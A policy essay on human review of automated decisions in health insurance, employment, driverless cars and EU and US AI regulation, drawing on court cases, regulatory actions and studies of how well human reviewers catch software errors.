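American health insurers have a much stronger incentive. They can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and each refusal saves them the price of the treatment as well as a reviewer's time. An insurer that pays out less can charge lower premiums and win customers from its rivals.

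Many states already required a doctor to make these refusals. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how Cigna, one of the largest insurers, had met that requirement. Its software, PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on a bill was one that Cigna thought justified each test or procedure. If it wasn't, a company doctor could sign the refusal in a batch with many others, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

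At 1.2 seconds per claim, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months. Cigna replied that the system sped up payment for routine procedures and didn't deny anyone care, because patients had already been treated. Those patients could still be billed. Cigna had formally kept the human check, but 1.2 seconds isn't enough time to examine a claim.

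A second controversy concerned nH Predict, a tool owned by a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. It compares patients leaving hospital with earlier patients to predict how many days they will need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the prediction, which is about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days.

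That November, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. They allege that more than 90% of appeals against refusals succeeded, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals, of which at least 18 would succeed. As with Australia's aged care reviews, the success rate is a poor guide to the other 9,980 refusals. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict only guides its staff, and that doctors decide on coverage using the criteria of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people.

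In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them, but let the breach-of-contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's documents had told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. Another federal judge allowed part of a class action against Cigna to proceed the same year. A contract claim can enforce a human check that an insurer has promised, but the insurer could remove the promise from next year's documents, which it couldn't do with a check required by a rule that binds every insurer.

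California's Senate Bill 1120, adopted in September 2024 and in effect since January 2025, allows only a doctor or another qualified health professional to refuse, delay or change care for reasons of medical necessity. Doctors also signed Cigna's batches of denials, so that provision alone would have changed little. The more important provision requires the professional to consider the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances and the recommendation of the doctor who requested the treatment. To enforce it, an inspector would have to look at how reviewers spend their time.

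Other states followed with their own versions. Since September 2025, Texas has barred reviewers from using an automated system to make a refusal, even in part. Maryland's law took effect that October and Nebraska's in January 2026. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal individually and use independent judgment.

Federal law generally prevents states from applying any of these laws to health plans that large employers fund themselves, or to Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare coverage. An insurer can therefore face a strict rule for one customer but not for another who works for a bigger company.

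Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient and to have a suitably qualified professional review a refusal before they issue it. Under guidance from February 2024, an insurer also can't end a patient's nursing home stay just because an algorithm predicted that the patient would be ready to leave. The government proposed further rules on AI in late 2024 but did not adopt them in its final rule the following April.

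In January 2026 the government also began using AI to screen requests for certain treatments under traditional Medicare, in a trial covering six states. A clinician must approve every refusal. But the companies running the screening earn a share of the money it saves, so they have much the same reason as private insurers to want clinicians to approve refusals quickly.

### California's SB 947

California applied a similar idea to employers in Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on one, a person must first corroborate the result with other information, such as personnel records, the worker's output or witness interviews. The employer may not use the result if the reviewer can't corroborate it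 or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026).

Afterwards, the employer must notify the worker in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The worker can then ask for a description of the data the software used.

The word "primarily" in SB 947 covers some cases that Article 22 might miss. Gellert and colleagues call it debatable whether Article 22 covers decisions that rest largely but not solely on software, such as when a bank employee follows an AI system's recommendation to refuse a loan. Under SB 947, an employer whose manager follows a software recommendation to dismiss someone probably has to corroborate it. Employers can still argue about what "primarily" means, for instance by claiming that the software's score was only one of five factors.

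SmarterArticles doubts that SB 947 will change much, and compares its requirement to an override that Amazon already had. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told American labour officials that the company's productivity system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon says that supervisors could override the system. The company dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year at a Baltimore warehouse that employed about 2,500. But SB 947 requires more than an override, because an employer can't dismiss a worker until someone has reviewed the decision and found other evidence for it.

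SB 947 was the second attempt. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in October 2025 because of its "unfocused notification requirements", which would have applied to businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". SB 7 would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems were used in decisions about them. State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, the new bill responded to the veto by requiring notice only after a decision, though it kept the human check.

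The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, told *The Guardian* that the state's new workplace laws "have teeth", but complained of having to jump through "10 hoops" for each tool. The paperwork is a burden, particularly for a small business that dismisses two people a year. Still, the law binds every employer in California, so complying wouldn't put the Chamber's members at a disadvantage to local rivals. Their opposition suggests that they don't expect the outcome in the first version of the table, where a rule that binds everyone makes every firm richer.

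Ochs may be overestimating how much the law deters firms. The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and workers can't sue under the law, so only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. If each wrongful dismissal counts as one violation and a proper review takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, skipping the review saves $100. That pays whenever the chance of a penalty is below 20%, even before allowing for delay. If the manager has to interview witnesses and the review takes twelve hours, it costs $600, so breaking the law would be cheaper even if the state caught every case.

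Employers have other reasons to comply. A worker who learns from the notice that software prompted the dismissal might sue under another law, such as one against discrimination, and the employer would want to show that a person had checked the decision. But a dishonest employer could also leave out the notice, so the worker might never learn that software was involved.

### Losses that nobody can see

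Article 22, the insurance laws and SB 947 each apply to every firm in the market they cover. The Amsterdam court that heard the Uber cases in March 2021 also ordered Ola, a rival taxi app, to explain how its software deducted money from drivers for invalid trips. Neither company could complain that the law favoured the other. In each field, someone also knew about the loss and had a reason to object, such as a driver locked out of the app, a patient with an unpaid bill or a worker without a job.

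A new lawsuit against Uber will show how a court handles losses that are harder for drivers to notice. Stichting WIE International, a Dutch foundation, alleges that Uber still breaks Article 22 by letting software decide which driver gets each trip and how much it pays. The foundation is suing on behalf of drivers in seven European countries, according to its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of the claim. Drivers know at once when they can't log in, but they never learn about better trips that the software gives to someone else. The foundation had to hire economists, who estimated that the system reduced hourly earnings for 48% of the Dutch drivers in their data, costing them an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate is preliminary and comes from one side of the dispute.

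The law on this point is unsettled. In 2021 the district court held that drivers had not shown that automatic matching with passengers affected them significantly. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that in 2023 the appeal court granted most of their requests for information about matching, pricing and fraud scores, even though it limited the right to such information to fully automated decisions with significant effects.

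If the foundation wins, human review will be much harder to provide for matching than it was for suspensions. A suspension can wait an hour for a reviewer, but passengers won't wait while a person compares drivers. Uber could have people set the matching rules and audit the results, as securities firms do with their trading limits, or it could let drivers complain afterwards. The court would have to decide whether either approach satisfies Article 22.

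To bind all rivals, a rule also has to apply wherever they operate. Uber can't escape Article 22 by moving its headquarters, because its drivers and passengers are in Europe, and a warehouse that serves Los Angeles has to be nearby. Call centres are easier to move. If SB 947 made it expensive to manage staff by software in California, a company could hire staff for the same work in Nevada or Manila, and a Californian competitor that kept its human reviewers would again be in the top right cell of the table, earning 6.

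## Do foreign rivals stop regulators from acting?

Foreign rivals should deter regulators less when regulators control access to the customers than when companies can do the work somewhere else. If California required a human check that added 50 cents to the cost of a taxi ride, American and Chinese companies would both pay it, because both need the state's permission to carry passengers. Call centers are different because a company can answer calls from Manila.

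National rules have the least reach over foreign rivals in military systems, since no country needs another's permission to arm itself. Aviation is the opposite case, because each country decides who may fly in its airspace. In 2019 American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX even though Boeing's main rival is European.

Driverless cars are a good test of whether control over access is enough. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, told a US Senate committee that the country was "locked in a global race with Chinese AV [autonomous vehicle] companies", according to Sherwood News' *Tesla and Google's Waymo to Senate committee*. If fear of losing that race stopped regulators, California, where Waymo has its headquarters, would probably be especially reluctant to act.

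### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, let Cruise sell rides around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency crews, frozen at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides which driverless cars may use the roads. At the time it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The DMV did neither, and Cruise agreed to halve its fleet.

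On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then drove on and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV accused Cruise of showing officials a video that ended before the dragging, and on 24 October it suspended the company's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash.

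The DMV used its power to stop Cruise's driverless cars. The suspension also restored a human override, because Cruise could still test cars with a person behind the wheel. Cruise soon withdrew its driverless cars nationwide. In 2024 it resumed limited driving with safety drivers in a few cities, but it never regained permission to operate without them in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

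No Chinese company took over Cruise's passengers. The closest case to a shift abroad was Pony.AI, which has roots in both California and China. The DMV withdrew its permit after one of its test cars hit a road divider in October 2021, then let the company return in late 2022 on the condition that it use a safety driver. California State Assembly staff note that Pony.AI has since moved its operations to China. California lost some research and jobs, but taxis operating in China can't compete for passengers in San Francisco.

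California had little reason to fear Chinese driverless taxis on its streets. In January 2025 the US government adopted a rule that bans the sale of cars with Chinese automated driving software, starting with 2027 models. American and Chinese companies compete mainly elsewhere, such as in the Gulf states. If California issued an order against Waymo, the company's local customers could switch only to other American companies or to human drivers. California is therefore a weaker test of whether foreign rivals stop regulators than talk of a race suggests.

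### Waymo leaves the freeways

In April 2026 the DMV adopted rules that gave it milder options. It can limit where, when and in what weather a company's cars drive, reduce its fleet, or require a test driver in the car. Local emergency officials can now order driverless cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

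The DMV needed the new options almost immediately. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and on 18 May 2026 its cars drove into freeway construction zones in the Bay Area. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a post by one passenger, who wrote that the car had "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. The DMV imposed a restriction, and Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide, issued a software recall for 3,871 vehicles, and brought the rides back from late July. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the utilities commission approved a large expansion of Waymo's service in August, including to Sacramento and San Diego.

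The software update didn't solve the problem. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. The order became public six days later, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026).

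A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the agency had found Waymo's freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the company's cars kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, 2026). The new rules also let the DMV revoke a permit if it finds an imminent hazard or an "unreasonable risk", a term they don't define, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

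Neither standard requires anyone to have been hurt. Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so a court case might have lacked a claimant with a loss. A safety agency can act on risk alone, and the DMV did so six days after the Burlingame incident. By contrast, Robodebt had hundreds of thousands of victims and lasted more than three years.

California's order did not apply in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo suspended freeway rides there too. It told the Associated Press that it was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel" (*Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, carried by ABC News, 2026). In early December there was still no date for a return, according to *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. To get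 the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

As it did with Cruise, the DMV used its power to stop operations, this time only on freeways. The human override has returned only in freeway tests, where a specialist can take the wheel. The order did not restore it on ordinary streets, where Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week without a driver, although remote staff can help a car in difficulty. Passengers who want to take the freeway can hire a human driver. Taxi services rarely lack replacement drivers, because so many people know how to drive.

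### Are Waymo's cars safer than human drivers?

Waymo has a serious case against tight restrictions. Its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of 58. Waymo (2026) also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

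The ban could cause injuries by sending passengers to human drivers if the cars are as safe on freeways, but the figures don't show that they are. An earlier version of Waymo's analysis used human crash rates on surface streets as its benchmark, and few of those crashes would have involved a car reaching a lane closed for roadworks at freeway speed. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the whole distance, too few to compare fatal crashes reliably.

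Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also warns that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so data from past miles may be a poor guide to today's cars (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). This can favour Waymo if the changes are improvements, but in this case the cars repeated an error that an update was supposed to have fixed.

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still have a dangerous defect in one situation. The DMV's order addresses that situation and lets Waymo keep driving on the streets where the evidence for its safety is strongest. Under the old rules, officials would have had to either suspend all of Waymo's driverless service or negotiate with the company, as they did with Cruise in August 2023.

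### China's response to the Xiaomi crash

China's government wants its carmakers to lead the world, so one might expect it to protect them from restrictions. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway in Anhui province with its driver assistance on. Roadworks had closed the lane ahead. According to Xiaomi, the system warned the driver of an obstacle and began to brake, and the driver took control about a second later. The car hit a concrete barrier within a few seconds of the warning, killing all three people inside.

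The driver formally had an override throughout. But a car at that speed covers 32 metres a second, so a driver who hasn't been watching the road has almost no time to use it.

On 16 April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in about 60 representatives of the car industry. It told them to stop advertising driver assistance as "autonomous" or "smart" driving, and to stop using software updates to test unfinished features on customers. In September it published a draft mandatory safety standard, intended to apply from 2027. The draft would require the system to check that the driver is paying attention, give warnings, and eventually lock out a driver who keeps ignoring them. These measures strengthen an existing override by making the driver more likely to be ready to use it.

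The rules bind every carmaker that sells in China, including Tesla, so they don't put Chinese companies at a disadvantage at home. The ministry still allows some automation. In December 2025 it approved the first two Chinese models that may drive themselves under certain conditions, but only on designated roads in Beijing and Chongqing and at no more than 80 km/h.

In spring 2026, a system failure left about a hundred of Baidu's driverless taxis standing in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside. The authorities then reportedly took similar action on robotaxis and stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars. This prevented companies from enlarging their fleets but did not put a person back in the cars already on the road.

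China's actions weaken the argument that American regulators must hold back because Chinese ones won't act. Each government was responding to a danger on its own roads, and neither appears to have restricted its companies for the other's benefit. A serious crash can also set a company back further than a pause would, as happened to General Motors.

### Could Congress overrule California?

Foreign rivalry didn't stop the DMV from acting, but it may help take away the DMV's power. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, would set federal safety standards for driverless cars and override state laws on them, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026). A House panel advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, a Democrat and one of the bill's original sponsors, withdrew her support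 and voted against that draft, though she still expected both parties to agree on a federal law.

Supporters have two arguments. The first is that companies will expand slowly if they have to satisfy different rules in each state. Thirty-four states have passed laws on driverless cars, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act*, and Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says in the committee's *Chairman Cruz* that the rules often conflict. The second argument is that Chinese companies already drive more miles. Driving more at home gives a company more data and revenue, which could help it win customers in Abu Dhabi or London.

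The patchwork argument is a good reason for a common standard, but it doesn't settle how strict the standard should be or who should enforce it. A federal agency could have the same power as California's DMV to take a fleet off the freeways. The Center for Auto Safety (2026), a consumer group, objected in testimony to Congress that some of the bills under discussion would both weaken federal safety powers and remove state and local protections.

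The second argument is about markets that neither California nor Congress controls, so it deserves more weight than the claim that a foreign rival would take over local rides. But the size of the effect is uncertain, because Waymo can keep collecting freeway data with specialists at the wheel, at higher cost. The ban is more likely to help Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, which Faisal describes as closing in on Waymo, than a foreign rival. California's order covers only Waymo, so it puts the company at a disadvantage that a rule binding every competitor would avoid, although the DMV could impose the same restriction on any company whose cars made the same mistakes.

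### Why the EU postponed its AI Act duties

Companies can supply hiring or lending software from abroad, but regulators may still have authority over its customers. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign suppliers who sell in the EU, and to some systems run elsewhere if people in the EU use the output. A Californian or Chinese company that sells hiring software to a German employer therefore has to design it so that people can oversee it, just as a German supplier does.

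The EU nevertheless postponed these duties, from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay that November as part of a plan to simplify the EU's digital laws.

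Proponents of a pause argued that Europe was falling behind the United States and China. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had made that case in an influential 2024 report on competitiveness, and a year later he called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Proponents also had a practical reason, because the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and several member states hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. A company that guessed at the requirements in 2026 might have had to redesign its system in 2027.

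Digital rights groups replied that a delay would leave people unprotected while companies kept using the systems. They also feared that it would invite further delays and reward companies that had done nothing to prepare. More than a hundred organisations opposed the Commission's wider plan as a rollback of fundamental rights.

The practical and competitive motives for the delay are hard to separate. The Commission originally wanted the duties to begin a few months after the standards were ready, or by the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest, which fits the practical explanation well. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which gave companies certainty but will delay the duties even if the standards are ready early. Late standards would probably have caused some delay even without foreign rivals, though competition made the delay easier to defend.

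How much the original dates would have hurt European companies depends on whether their competitors faced the same rule. For a bank that lends only to people in Germany, human oversight costs about the same per loan as it does for a foreign bank with German customers. But suppose a German machine exporter with €50 million in annual sales spends €200,000 a year overseeing the software that screens its job applicants. A South Korean rival with no such rule would have an advantage equal to 0.4% of the German firm's sales, which is real but small compared with differences in wages or energy prices.

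South Korea sees AI as vital to its exports, but it still adopted a rule requiring human supervision of "high-impact" AI before the EU's version applied. The rule is part of its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

During the delay, the EU continued to enforce an older check, Article 22 of its privacy law. The Dutch authority fined Uber 15 days after the AI Act's original date. The fine concerned drivers on European streets, whom Uber could not replace with drivers abroad.

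### American moves against state AI laws

In the United States, China has been a more explicit reason to remove rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In a December executive order, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome.

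The order criticised a Colorado law by name. As passed in 2024, that law gave people a right to appeal, with human review where technically feasible, if an AI system contributed to refusing them something important, such as a job or a loan.

The administration argues that a start-up can't follow 50 sets of rules, that a few large states could end up setting policy for everyone, and that China has a single national government and won't wait. Trump softened this position slightly in early November 2026, saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they don't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

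Critics reply that Congress has not passed a national law to replace the state ones, so removing them would leave no rules in their place. Many state laws also regulate how companies use AI on local people. Requiring a Colorado bank to have a person reconsider refused loans does not help Chinese AI developers. Competition with China is a stronger argument against rules on developing the most capable models, where a delay might lose a country its lead, than against state laws like these.

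An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. More than nine months after Trump's order, California's governor signed SB 947, which requires human corroboration before many dismissals. The Senate's vote also suggests that foreign rivalry wasn't enough to persuade politicians of either party to give up state rules without a replacement. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may still discourage smaller states from introducing bills, and there would be little record of this.

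### When the value is military

Armed forces can't rely on a regulator to bind the other side. In the war in Ukraine, for example, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. A drone that can finish its attack without the operator is more likely to hit its target, so both sides have a strong reason to remove a human check. If one side kept the operator in control, it would lose more drones without getting the enemy to do the same. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it doesn't address this problem.

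Rivals can agree on a check when both expect to be safer with it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much, since neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake. But the statement doesn't provide for inspections, and it protects a check that already existed. No outside authority has publicly forced a major military power to restore a human check it had removed.

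### How one market's rule spreads abroad

Outside the military, a large market's rules can sometimes change what companies do in other countries without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article about the EU. Companies adopt the EU's rule worldwide because they need its customers and find it cheaper to run one version of a product than two. Bradford argues that the effect requires a large market, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and rules that target something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. It must also be difficult or expensive for companies to treat the regulated market separately.

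For a human check, the last requirement is often the obstacle. A company that cares only about cost will extend a rule to the rest of the world if:

S > c × N

A company will extend a required check to customers elsewhere if that costs less than keeping a separate version for the regulated market. Suppose a separate EU version costs €5 million a year and the company has 30 million customers outside the EU. If the law requires a stop button that costs 5 cents per customer per year, extending it costs €1.5 million a year, so the company will put it in every version. If the law requires human review that costs €2 per customer per year, extending it costs €60 million a year, so the company will hire reviewers only for its EU customers.

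Stop power built into a product should therefore spread to other countries more easily than prior review or review on complaint, which need staff for each additional case. Uber, for example, can give drivers in Amsterdam a human review without offering one in Atlanta. A company can also keep a product out of the regulated market, as Apple did when it delayed several AI features in the EU in 2024, citing the bloc's competition rules.

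Waymo's nationwide pause is a domestic example of a rule that did spread. California's order halted driverless freeway rides in three other states within a day. The same software drives Waymo's cars in Burlingame and Phoenix, so a fault on a freeway in one city is evidence of a fault in the other. If Waymo had kept carrying passengers on Arizona's freeways and a car had hit a road worker, the company would have had trouble explaining why it ignored California's finding. Waymo said it was also reviewing its own performance, so it wasn't simply obeying California.

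Governments can also copy one another's laws, although they may drop the human check when they do. Brazil modelled much of its 2018 data protection law on the EU's, including a right to have a person review decisions made solely by software. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the requirement that the reviewer be human, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups. Brazilians can still ask for a review, but another piece of software may carry it out.

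## Did the restored checks work, and did they last?

How much Brazilians lost when Brazil let software review automated decisions depends on how many mistakes human reviewers would have caught. Hardly anyone has published error rates from before and after human checks were restored, in Michigan or elsewhere, so the best evidence comes from studies of people checking software in other settings.

### Green's case against human oversight

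*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, bills and policy documents that rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and argues that people usually can't.

Twenty of the 41 documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 does. An organisation can get round such a rule by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 stress that staff are free to disagree with the software, but Green finds that people use this freedom badly. London police using live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode advice to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Several suggest explaining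 the software to reviewers, but in some experiments explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more.

Human checks are difficult because an agency usually adopts software for predicting better than its staff, and then asks the same staff to spot its errors. Green adds that a nominal reviewer gives managers someone to blame. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy investigative work".

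Green would bar an agency from using such software until it had presented evidence that its reviewers improve decisions and had won public approval. Few agencies could meet that standard today. But Green also cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Later studies help clarify when people can do this.

### How people respond to a machine's advice

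*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. They had four minutes per round to pick three of five candidates for an interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, to disguise the study's purpose. Participants who saw no recommendations, or even-handed ones, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI recommended candidates of only one race, participants followed it about 90% of the time, whichever race it favoured (University of Washington, *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds*, 2025). The participants weren't working as recruiters and nobody's job was at stake, so a company's own staff might be more careful.

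Professionals in a European Commission experiment were less obedient, but that didn't make them better reviewers. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some had no AI, some had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had.

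Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the discriminatory AI still swayed them. They tended to favour women when deciding on their own, neither sex with the fair AI, and men with the discriminatory AI. Although they often ignored the AI's advice, they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

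Neither experiment shows whether overrides lead to better results in real cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines this in 37,855 bail cases from a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Software scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The 62 judges could override its recommendation for any reason. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 2024).

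A judge who frees more people will see more of them get into trouble, without necessarily being worse at judging risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. If a judge freed 80 of 100 defendants, they compared that group with the 80 whom the software scored as safest. Some of the software's 80 had stayed in jail, so nobody knew what they would have done if released. But the court assigned judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom other judges had freed.

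On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 24 more people for every 1,000 released. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than chance. The 10% who did better than the software had about as much experience as their colleagues but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on facts the software didn't have, such as mental health, drug use and money problems, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

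The average supports Green. However, bail suits software unusually well, because by law judges must consider only the risk of misconduct, and software can learn to predict that from past cases. Ana's caseworker only has to notice two identical wages and make a phone call, which doesn't require predicting better than software.

### A Danish job portal where review helped

Human review improved outcomes at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies there between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 candidates, and a recruiter could pick from the list, search the database by hand, or do both. Recruiters could not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

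Kaya and Bogers divided a woman's chance of being selected by a man's, so a score of 1 means equal chances and a lower score means women were less likely to be selected. In the vacancies where recruiters looked at the software's list, its top suggestions scored 0.71. The candidates recruiters chose to contact from the list scored 0.79, and adding those they then found themselves raised the score to 0.85. When recruiters skipped the list, the score was 0.81.

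The recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. Kaya also works for Jobindex, and the study measured gender balance, not who would have done the job best. But the results for the list itself suggest that scrutiny mattered. Candidates recruiters only saw on the list scored 0.65, those whose details they opened scored 0.74, and those they contacted scored 0.79.

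### What a reviewer needs

Jobindex gave its recruiters most of what a reviewer needs:

- **Time.** Recruiters looked at about 106 CVs per vacancy and opened about 24 of them. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds per claim, could not have opened any.
- **Information that the software lacks.** The best bail judges had it, and Australia's aged care assessors get it by meeting the applicant. A clearer view of the machine's own work is a poor substitute. In one of three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate.
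- **Authority to change the result.** TechDispatch (2025) lists the belief that reviewers have this authority among common mistaken assumptions about oversight. Australia's assessors had it on paper for a few months in 2025 and then lost it.
- **No penalty for disagreeing.** The professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. If an employer treats every override as a mistake or a cost, its reviewers will make few of them.

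A reviewer can have all of this and still stop paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked people who review computer code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews. The changes they reviewed hadn't become smaller, and approval of code written by humans fell over the same period. Some of the increase may reflect justified trust, since experienced reviewers may have learned what the agents do well. But a benefits office that restored prior review would have reason to worry if its caseworkers approved 80% of cuts in January and 94% in December.

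More accurate software may make human checks worse. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters that tested whether people make less effort when they have a more accurate AI. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately.

Some methods can keep reviewers alert. Green cites evidence that people do better if they make a preliminary decision before they see the software's answer. Airports insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff check, and a benefits office could similarly put a few known errors among the cases its staff review.

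### How three bans on facial recognition loosened

Governments can also remove a check openly. The record of American bans on police use of facial recognition shows clearly how long such rules last, although these bans are not reversals.

New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a sharp rise in killings, the city council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it to identify suspects in violent crimes. The mayor and the police had argued that they needed it to solve those crimes. The new rules required trained examiners at a state centre to review possible matches. But from early 2023, a private camera network that scanned faces in the street also sent police automatic alerts that bypassed the examiners. The police superintendent suspended the alerts in April 2025, a month before *The Washington Post* revealed them.

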